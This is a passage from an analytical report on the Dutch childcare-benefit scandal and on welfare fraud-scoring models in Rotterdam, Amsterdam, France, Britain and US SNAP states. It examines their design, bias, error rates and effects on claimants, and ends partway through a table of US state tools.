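Victims were much more likely than other claimants to have an order, but this was already true before the authority wrongly corrected their benefit, and it was equally true of the matched families. CBS found no evidence of an effect, either on average or among single parents, low-income families or families with a migration background. It originally stated in a heading that being a victim does not raise the chance of an order. In January 2023 it changed the heading to state only that it had found no evidence of an average effect, which is more accurate.

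The study rules out a large average effect but not a small one. With about 5,000 families in each group, it could easily have missed a true difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about 40 of the roughly 200 victims' households that had an order. CBS also drew its comparison families from people the government had not recognised as victims by July 2022, when it was still processing applications. CBS chose those who most resembled victims, so some probably were victims, which would hide part of any effect.

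CBS also did not know the size of each debt, so a family that had to repay €1,500 counted the same as one that had to repay €50,000. Many of the orders it studied left the child at home. Removals were too rare to analyse separately, so CBS could not tell whether placements in care rose above the rate among comparable families.

Other research examined how children came to be removed from their homes. *Het kind van de rekening*, a study by the justice inspectorate, found that being a victim or being labelled a fraudster was not itself a factor in families' contact with child protection, but that money problems worsened other difficulties at home. A government-appointed committee on removals, the Commissie onderzoek uithuisplaatsingen, analysed case files and interviewed families. It concluded that the scandal had played a crucial role in the removal of 2,000 to 3,000 children, according to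 Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025).

The committee interviewed 35 children and 61 parents, and concluded that none of these children would have gone into care if someone had dealt with the effects of the accusation earlier. All of the interviewees had volunteered and the committee had no comparison group, so the interviews are better suited to showing how a debt could add to a family's problems until a court intervened. This could have happened to dozens of families, or even several hundred, without affecting CBS's averages noticeably.

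### Debt, work and health

No comparable study has measured the scandal's effects on victims' debts, incomes, employment or health. Van der Grient and Kay (2021), in *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*, asked possible victims about problems with money, work, housing and wellbeing. Such a survey shows what help people say they need, but it cannot separate problems the tax authority caused from those that poor families might have had anyway.

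CBS planned a feasibility study to find out whether official records could answer the question. *Haalbaarheidsstudie toeslagenaffaire onderzoek* (CBS, 2023) set out the plan, which covered finances, housing, care, family and work and used the same kind of matching as before. CBS also planned to account for the size of each debt if it could get the data. In October 2025 it ended the part on children because it could not reliably compare their lives before and after the scandal, according to a parliamentary question and the government's reply (Dijk and Palmen, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*).

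Some young people say they took out student loans to support their families, which would have passed part of their parents' debt on to them. The government refused to link victims' records to those of the student loan agency. It argued that the link would show how much the young people owed but not why, and that it did not intend to cancel the loans in any case. The first point is fair, but even a simple total would show whether victims' children owe more than other students from similar families.

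In the matching study, parents who had defaulted on their health insurance premiums had 3.6 times the odds of becoming victims compared with otherwise similar parents. These parents were presumably more likely to miss part of their childcare bill too, and the all-or-nothing rule would then have turned that shortfall into a much larger debt. The result doesn't prove this explanation, since people in arrears may also have drawn more scrutiny, but it suggests that the authority's demands fell disproportionately on people already in financial trouble.

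### Compensation and its delays

In December 2020 the government decided to pay €30,000 to every parent who applied, if the authority had wrongly withheld or reclaimed at least €1,500 of their childcare benefit. Parents with larger losses can claim more. By late 2022 the average payment was about €43,000, according to CBS, although more than half of parents had received €30,000 or less.

The flat sum was meant to get money to people quickly, but it has made it harder to tell who was badly harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims had received compensation (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). The minister responsible rejected this description in a written reply to parliament (Palmen's *Antwoord van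 staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)* (2026)). If NRC is even partly right, studies that treat all recognised victims alike will understate the harm to those with large debts.

The first stages of compensation are nearly complete. By late 2025, 97 per cent of applicants had received a full assessment, and the government had dealt with 98 per cent of victims' debts to public bodies and 99 per cent of their eligible private debts. Most of the remaining work concerns extra compensation for losses such as missed income. Parents can apply for this through MijnHerstel, a government website that opened last winter, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). They can also tell their story to the foundation SGH, which works out an amount.

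Four in five parents choose SGH, although they can get an offer through the website within a month and SGH takes about three times as long (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). Parents may have to wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim, according to a newspaper report cited in Moinat's *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The foundation settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At the present rate, it would settle about 4,500 claims in the 15 months from October 2026, when roughly 10,000 are required. The whole operation is on course to cost €12 billion, and thousands of formal objections are still open, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

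Children of victims have received up to €10,000 each, depending on their age. The government describes this as voluntary support for their future, not compensation for harm. However, in a case brought by the children of one victim, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The court published its judgment on 25 November 2026, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, who are members of parliament, have asked the government about its consequences.

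It is not known whether compensation has restored families' finances, because nobody appears to have tracked victims' incomes, savings and new debts after the payments and compared them with those of similar families. CBS's feasibility study would not have shown this either, because its planned data ended in 2018, before the payments began. Settling old debts must have helped many families, since creditors could otherwise have taken much of the money.

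The government still pays childcare benefit in advance and settles it later. In 2025 it again postponed a reform of the benefit meant to reduce repayment demands. The number of households with problematic debts to the benefits office, for childcare or other benefits, rose from about 79,000 in 2018 to 163,000 in 2023. The government attributes most of the increase to its decision to pause collection during the pandemic, which left old debts unpaid for longer.

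## Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France: scores that choose whom to investigate

Three systems show what a fraud score does by itself more clearly than the Dutch childcare scandal, where most of the debt came from a repayment rule. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients until 2021, Amsterdam tested a more carefully designed model in 2023, and the French family-benefit agency still scores millions of households. Journalists have examined the inner workings of both Dutch models, and the French agency published its code in January 2026.

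### How a fraud score is trained

Analysts start with people the agency has already investigated, because those are the only cases with a known outcome. They label each case as a breach or no breach, and choose which facts the model may use, such as age, earnings or missed appointments. The agency then ranks all current recipients by the model's scores and investigates those who score above a set threshold.

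A score can be much better than chance and still mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 500 of a city's 10,000 recipients have committed a serious breach, and the city investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores.

| | Serious breach | No serious breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 350 | 8,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

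A thousand people chosen at random would include about 50 with a breach, so selecting by score finds three times as many. Yet the city still investigates 850 people who have no breach and misses 350 of the 500 breaches.

The training data can also mislead the model, because agencies rarely investigate people at random. Suppose an agency investigated 100 women after tips from neighbours and found 40 breaches, then investigated 100 men by checking everyone in one district and found 20. If women and men break the rules equally often, the difference arose because the tips were a better way of finding breaches than the district check. The model would still learn that women are twice as risky. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an audit of Rotterdam's model by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes this mechanism.

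This error arises when the agency selects people from different groups in different ways, or when inspectors search some people's affairs harder than others'. Investigating one group more often is not enough to cause it, because the model compares rates of breaches among the people investigated. Retraining the model on new results may not correct the error, because the agency learns little about low scorers it no longer investigates. The best safeguard is to keep investigating some people at random.

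### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them with a model built with the consultancy Accenture and selected, on average, about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year for investigation. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, the length of a person's current or last relationship, and the number of days they had had financial problems. Some inputs came from caseworkers' judgments, including comments on people's appearance. The software applied 500 short series of questions to each person's data, each series designed to correct the errors of the ones before, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

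Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and published its findings with the magazine Wired in March 2023. It had asked dozens of cities for similar material, but only Rotterdam handed over a working model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of each input in a web file. The file's source code contained the individual records, without names. The city later said this should not have happened.

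Rotterdam's model selected about 1,000 people a year for investigation, several thousand in total, and only some of them lost money. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which appears to be a mistake.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, about 21 per cent had broken some rule. If the 50 per cent means that the model raised this rate by half, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 breaches with the model and 210 without it. The other 685 people investigated with the model would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random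 guessing". That is a little harsh, since finding 105 more breaches would be useful to a city. But a breach could be any unreported change in someone's finances or living situation, so many of the 315 would not have been fraud in the ordinary sense.

Braun and colleagues tested which groups the model flagged more often. For some comparisons they used the real records. For others they made two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, such as listing everyone as a woman in one copy and as a man in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores must come from that characteristic. They counted the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk, as the city's code did.

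| Comparison | Relative chance of a high-risk score | Other characteristics held equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch compared with good Dutch | 2.2 times | Yes |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 times | Yes |
| People with financial problems compared with people without | More than 2 times | No |
| A typical "migrant mother" compared with a single Dutch man | More than 5 times | Several changed at once |

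The pattern did not hold for every minority, since Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores. The result for financial problems matters most for a poverty trap, because such problems are one of the main reasons people need welfare. In Rotterdam, people with financial problems were more likely to face an investigation that could reduce or end their payments.

Unequal scores do not prove that the model was wrong about these groups, because some groups may break the rules more often. Checking whether it was wrong would require comparing its errors for women and men, or for people with good and poor Dutch. Braun and colleagues could not do this because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations.

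But the training data gives good reason to distrust what the model learned. About half of the people in it had a recorded breach, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample. Some were in the data because of anonymous tips, and others because of campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, with nearly three times the weight of the next, and younger people scored higher.

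Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists obtained it. Government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results, according to a Wired article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city said it had changed the inputs four times and concluded that it could never make the model entirely free of bias. It also acknowledged that the model's language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

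The city defended the checks by arguing that if it finds an unreported change early, it can correct the benefit before the recipient builds up a large debt. This is a fair argument for frequent checks, but it applies equally to checks on people chosen at random.

### Smart Check, a careful design

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The model scored new welfare applications before the city had paid anything. Ordinarily a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing more than half the time. The city wanted software to do this screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications they checked. It estimated internally that catching mistakes early would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

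Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other details that could reveal ethnicity. They also chose a model that let people see how each input affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator but were not rejected because of the score. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model could still learn to repeat caseworkers' mistakes.

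Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the city consulted widely. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, did not approve it. The council persuaded the designers to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council's participation as meaningful, though the council could not stop the pilot.

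In May 2022 the city tested the first version on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that version's results on several measures of fairness.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
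| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but on the last it treated Dutch applicants worse. The results differ because investigators judged that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications needed investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones (calculated from the table). When those rates differ, no model that makes mistakes can treat both groups equally on every measure. The rates may also be biased, since they depend on investigators' judgment.

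Amsterdam chose the second measure, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. This makes sense if the main harm is being investigated for nothing. To even out the shares, the designers gave less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between parents and other applicants also grew, and the city had not checked the results for parents.

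The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first version of the model had been biased against men and foreigners. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

In the summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

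The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was suited to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigating. In practice, caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been a simple fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, as 1,600 applications is not many once they are divided into groups, but the city could not rule out discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year or so to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

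Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks the idea itself was wrong, because past records cannot tell a government how a particular citizen will behave. He also warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women. He asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

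Berkers is right that stopping the pilot did not help the people caseworkers wrongly flag. But the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model, which had led to more investigations with about the same accuracy. The test of the caseworkers may be the project's strongest result, and the city could use it to improve their decisions without any model. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

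### The French family-benefit score

Cnaf, the French family-benefit agency, and its local offices pay 13.8 million households, which include nearly half the population. They pay family allowances, housing aid, a basic income support called RSA, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people in low-paid work. The agency has used versions of a risk score since about 2010. It introduced the current one in January 2026 and published the code that month. It had previously refused to release the version in use.

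Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) says that the score prompted fewer than 1 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024. But about 29 million of those were automatic comparisons of records. Inspectors carried out the other 2.5 million by examining documents or meeting people, and the score prompted 6.5 per cent of these, or roughly 160,000. The agency's opponents in court say that most of those 160,000 were in-person checks, the most intrusive kind.

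The model predicts whether the agency has overpaid a household by more than €600 over six months. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in which each recorded fact multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed number, its odds ratio:

odds of a large overpayment = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

*Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026), a legal brief for organisations challenging the score, lists the published odds ratios. A ratio above 1 raises the score and one below 1 lowers it. The agency has filled in recipients' income declarations in advance since March 2025, so until 2027 it combines one model for the months before that change with another for the months after.

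| Household's circumstances | Before pre-filled declarations | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| RSA entitlement changed at least twice in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Self-employment (before the change, a recent move into it) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Income of about twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

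Suppose a household starts with a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If it receives €700 a month in benefits, including €260 in *prime d'activité*, and has gone off RSA and back on, the newer model multiplies its odds by 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8, or about 8.4, which raises its chance to 31 per cent. If a household with the same starting chance has an income of twice the minimum wage and none of the other circumstances, its chance falls to 2 per cent.

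Low income in itself barely raises the score. An income between 0.6 and 1.5 times the minimum wage has a ratio of 1.1, and only in the older model. Receiving benefits meant for people on low incomes raises the score more, as does having an unstable income or entitlement. The agency itself links some of these inputs to irregular earnings and unstable work.

Cnaf excluded nationality, sex, address, online behaviour and the results of earlier checks from the new version. It says that it cannot leave out a household's economic situation, and told the court that the score tends "by construction" to select poorer households more than better-off ones, though it selects fewer with no income. The arithmetic supports this, because an overpayment of €600 over six months is €100 a month, and a household that receives less than that cannot have been overpaid that much. The agency would therefore check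 poorer families more often even if the score predicted perfectly, because it chose to look for large overpayments.

The agency also says that it aims to pay the right amount, and that checks correct honest errors and uncover underpayments as well as fraud. Inspectors do sometimes find that the agency owes a family money, but only as a side effect, because the model searches only for overpayments. Cnaf could search for underpayments too by training a second model on past cases in which it paid too little.

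The most detailed figures on who gets checked come from an October 2025 study by Cnaf's statisticians, which Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh submitted to the court in *Mémoire en réplique*. In 2024, RSA recipients made up 13 per cent of all recipients but accounted for 51 per cent of the checks that the score prompted. Lone parents made up 16 per cent of recipients and accounted for 49 per cent of those checks. These figures are for the previous model, but nearly all the same groups were also over-represented among the new model's high scores.

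A group with a moderately higher risk can take up a much larger share of the very highest scores, as in Moon and colleagues' model of scarce help, so over-representation on this scale doesn't prove that the model overstates these families' risk. A better test would be to compare how often checks find overpayments among high-scoring lone parents and among other high scorers. According to the November 2025 minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which would mean choosing people at random or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously.

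Fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that it discriminates and that it breaks European data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The agency replies that an inspector always decides whether to open a check, and that 37 per cent of people with scores between 0.9 and 1 were not checked in the following year. However, the chance of a check rose from 28 per cent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 per cent for the highest band, and the ethics committee heard that inspectors check almost all of the top 1 per cent. Inspectors clearly have some discretion, but the score strongly influences whom they choose.

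In October 2025 France's rights ombudsman told the court that Cnaf had not shown the score to be free of indirect discrimination. Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), and the parties expected a hearing that spring. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

### What an investigation costs a claimant

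An investigation can cost a claimant money even if it finds nothing. According to the Pulitzer Center article, an applicant in Amsterdam may have to wait for her first payment while investigators ask for bank records or call her to a meeting. When investigators look into someone already on welfare, they may demand repayment, which leaves some people in debt. In Rotterdam, investigations led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits, sometimes over small errors.

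The checks can be humiliating too. Inspectors in Rotterdam reportedly went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes. A former French inspector told La Quadrature du Net (2026) that colleagues checked whether claimants lived alone by noting the number plates of cars parked outside their homes and asking the police who owned them. Most people who face this type of check are women. Cnaf told the court that a check merely requires a person to answer an inspector's questions, but the ombudsman described it as intrusive, a source of anxiety and possibly stigmatising.

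A high score may also make the check harsher. Vincent Dubois, who studied inspectors for Cnaf, found that when the model selected a file, they tended to presume fraud and investigate accordingly. One employee told him that inspectors felt there must be something to find if they had been sent.

The audits of Rotterdam and Amsterdam counted whom the models flagged and, in Amsterdam, how often the flags were wrong. They did not track people's rent, debts or health afterwards. Cnaf does report how much fraud it detects, which was €508.8 million in 2025 by all methods combined.

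The harm from an investigation could also affect a person's later scores. Rotterdam's model counted the days a person had financial problems, so an investigation that delayed her rent money might have raised her score afterwards. In France, a check that led the agency to stop and then restore someone's RSA could do the same, if the agency records this as a change in entitlement. Because Rotterdam chose some people to investigate at random, a researcher could test for these effects by comparing their later debts, benefits and scores with those of recipients who were eligible for the draw but not chosen.

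## Universal Credit and SNAP: models that choose claims for review

Britain's benefits department and several American states are adopting software that picks out cases for staff to check, like the Rotterdam and French scores. The department has used a model since 2021 to screen requests for an advance on Universal Credit and is testing another on claims it already pays. The American states want to find mistakes in SNAP cases because a 2025 law will make them pay part of the cost of benefits if they make too many mistakes.

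### Screening requests for an advance

Universal Credit is Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The first payment usually arrives about five weeks after a claim, so people without savings can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they repay from later payments. In the 2024–25 financial year, the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

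In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that online applications for Universal Credit advances had led to about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with several new controls, including a model that assesses requests for advances. According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, it was trained on the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, an employee reviews the request and decides whether to pay.

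The employee does not see the score and is not told that a model chose the case, and some requests in the same queue come from a control group. This is a sensible safeguard, since French inspectors tended to presume fraud when they knew a score had selected a file. The record contains little else about how the model works. The department withheld 17 fields, including how many requests the model flags, because it believes the details would help fraudsters.

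The model's benefits look small. DWP told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, equal to less than 0.2 per cent of the number of advances paid. Most of the fall in fraud came from the other controls. Trendall reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that the department would not say whether the savings had covered the cost of the model.

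The department's more favourable figure comes from its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025). Staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in a random sample. The assessment gives only this ratio, so it doesn't show what share of flags were wrong. Official statistics put fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £800 million paid, or 7.5 per cent. As a rough estimate, if 7.5 per cent of the random sample were fraudulent, about 22 per cent of the flagged requests would be, and the other 78 per cent would be false positives. With 2,300 correct flags a year, the model would have wrongly flagged more than 8,000 people a year. The true number could be higher, because £60 million is the top of the official range, or lower, because the statistics leave out fraud that staff stop before payment.

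For most of these people the harm is probably slight. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, while unflagged requests were usually paid the day they were made. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a week's wait would matter a good deal to someone who asked for an advance to buy food. Staff may also reject an honest request. The claimant can then appeal or ask again, and her main Universal Credit claim continues separately.

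### Who gets flagged

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often staff then rejected the flagged ones. The department counts a rejection as a correct flag. Multiplying the two rates gives the relative rate of fraud that the model found in each group.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag was correct | Relative rate of fraud found |
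|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The model overestimated the risk for older claimants. It flagged those aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the flags were much less likely to be correct. For people aged 66 and over, the ratio was 49 to 1, though very few people of that age can claim Universal Credit and they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

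It was less critical of the results for couples and for people who reported an illness, which it called "good" because both ratios were below 1. This is a weak test, because the model flagged couples almost as often as single people even though it found a fifth as much fraud among them, so it overestimated couples' risk too. If 40 per cent of flags on single people were correct, fewer than 10 per cent of flags on couples were.

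The result for foreign nationals is harder to judge. Flags on their requests were correct about as often as flags on British nationals' requests, so the model may have been detecting a real difference in fraud. Fraudsters may also present themselves differently, since someone using a false identity may invent a nationality or age. But an honest foreign applicant was more than twice as likely as an honest British one to face a check. Amsterdam faced the same conflict between these two measures of fairness and chose to equalise wrongful checks.

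The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model after hearing concerns about discrimination. It closed the matter in August 2026 after the department showed it confidential evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, according to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That rules out the most direct form of discrimination but does not explain the 2.27 figure, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality.

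The assessment covers age but no other characteristic that British equality law protects. The department did not analyse answers to its optional questions, such as those on ethnicity, because fewer than 70 per cent of the people flagged had answered them. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An internal analysis from February 2024 had reported significant differences by disability and marital status as well as by age and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In the 2025 assessment, the department said that its data on illness and couples could not stand in for the legal categories of disability and marital status.

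### Targeted Case Review

The advances model affects a single payment at the start of a claim, but Targeted Case Review can affect a person's whole income because the department is checking claims it already pays. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the English advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a review may find that someone is getting too much or too little, or that there may be fraud.

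The department asks the claimant for evidence of her circumstances, typically bank statements and proof of identity and rent, and an agent goes through it with her. The department recovers any overpayment and may add a penalty or prosecute, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the Child Poverty Action Group. The department planned to have 5,900 agents on this work by March 2025. It first reviewed claims made during the pandemic, when it had relaxed its checks.

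In 2024–25, 20 per cent of the claims reviewed were incorrect, fewer than the department had expected (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). The other four in five claimants went through a review even though their claims were correct. The reviews still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, slightly more than planned. The 20 per cent figure does not separate overpayments from underpayments, and a review that finds an underpayment leaves the claimant better off.

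It is also unclear how often payments stop during a review. According to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, the department used to routinely suspend claims that its fraud detection software flagged, but Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that it had stopped after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". The department can still suspend a claimant's payments and eventually close her claim if she doesn't send the evidence, and missing evidence is why so many people in Indiana lost their benefits.

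Claimants can also be reviewed repeatedly. In December 2026 a disabled woman said that the department had "destroyed" her life by reviewing her claim again and again, although it knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts (Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026)). This is one person's account, and nothing in it suggests that a model selected her. But a model that scores a claimant highly because of something that doesn't change, such as a complicated household, may keep selecting that person after each review finds nothing wrong.

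In November 2026 the department told MPs that it was running a limited live test of a model that helps choose claims for these reviews. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions. But a claimant under review has to find her bank statements and wait for the result, whatever staff decide.

The disclosure seems to contradict an answer the government gave a few weeks earlier. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. On 22 October the minister Lilian Greenwood replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)).

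Both statements can be true if one reads the answer narrowly. The advances model sends a request to an employee, who decides whether to pay it, and the department does not count this as a fraud investigation. Greenwood's answer describes Targeted Case Review as a check on the accuracy of claims. A review may lead to a fraud investigation, but an employee makes that referral, so the model contributes only indirectly. The answer was still unhelpful. It gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for, although the department had published some for the advances model, and a reader could easily have concluded that no model was choosing which claimants to check.

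A good model could reduce the number of correct claims that are reviewed. If it raised the share of reviewed claims that are incorrect from 20 to 30 per cent, a thousand reviews would affect 700 people with correct claims instead of 800. The department could also find the same number of errors with a third fewer reviews. But it may well prefer to do as many reviews as before and find more errors, since it has promised to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31.

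### What a SNAP error costs a state

American states have a more immediate financial reason to look for errors. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, while the states run the programme. From October 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, will require any state with an error rate of 6 per cent or more to pay a share of the benefits.

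| State's error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | Annual cost to a state that issues $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

The cost rises in steps, so a very small change in accuracy can be worth $100 million to such a state. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national error rate of 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year and cites a Brookings analysis which found that 35 states would have to contribute at that year's rates. States with particularly high error rates can delay payment by up to two years. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group that opposes the cost shift, points out that this penalises more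 accurate states. The same law cuts the federal contribution to administrative costs, so states have less money for caseworkers just as mistakes become more expensive.

The error rate is not a fraud rate. Reviewers re-examine a sample of cases, add the overpayments to the underpayments, and divide by the benefits paid:

error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid

If a state overpays one household by $30 and underpays another by $30, its errors total $60. Most errors are unintentional, whether made by claimants or the agency.

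The formula leaves out eligible people who get nothing because the state wrongly turned them away. Federal reviewers measure those mistakes separately, and the results do not affect the state's share of benefit costs. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $200 a month each and makes $20,000 of errors, an error rate of 10 per cent. Half of that $20,000 involves 100 households whose wages change from week to week. If all 100 lose SNAP at recertification because they can't produce enough payslips, the errors fall to $10,000 out of $180,000, or 5.6 per cent. The state's share of the cost drops from 15 per cent to nothing, even if all 100 households were eligible.

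No state need intend this. It would be enough for officials to ask for more proof whenever a case looks complicated.

### Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia

Much of what is known about the states' new tools comes from reporter Rebecca Plevin's investigation for Proof News, which Blake summarises. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), an interview with Plevin, calls the systems untested.

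| State | Tool | When it looks at a case | What a flag leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules | Before the state approves it | An eligibility specialist looks at the possible error and decides |
| Nevada | SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, for about $1 million | While analysing the state's caseload | Workers start with the cases that have the highest risk scores |
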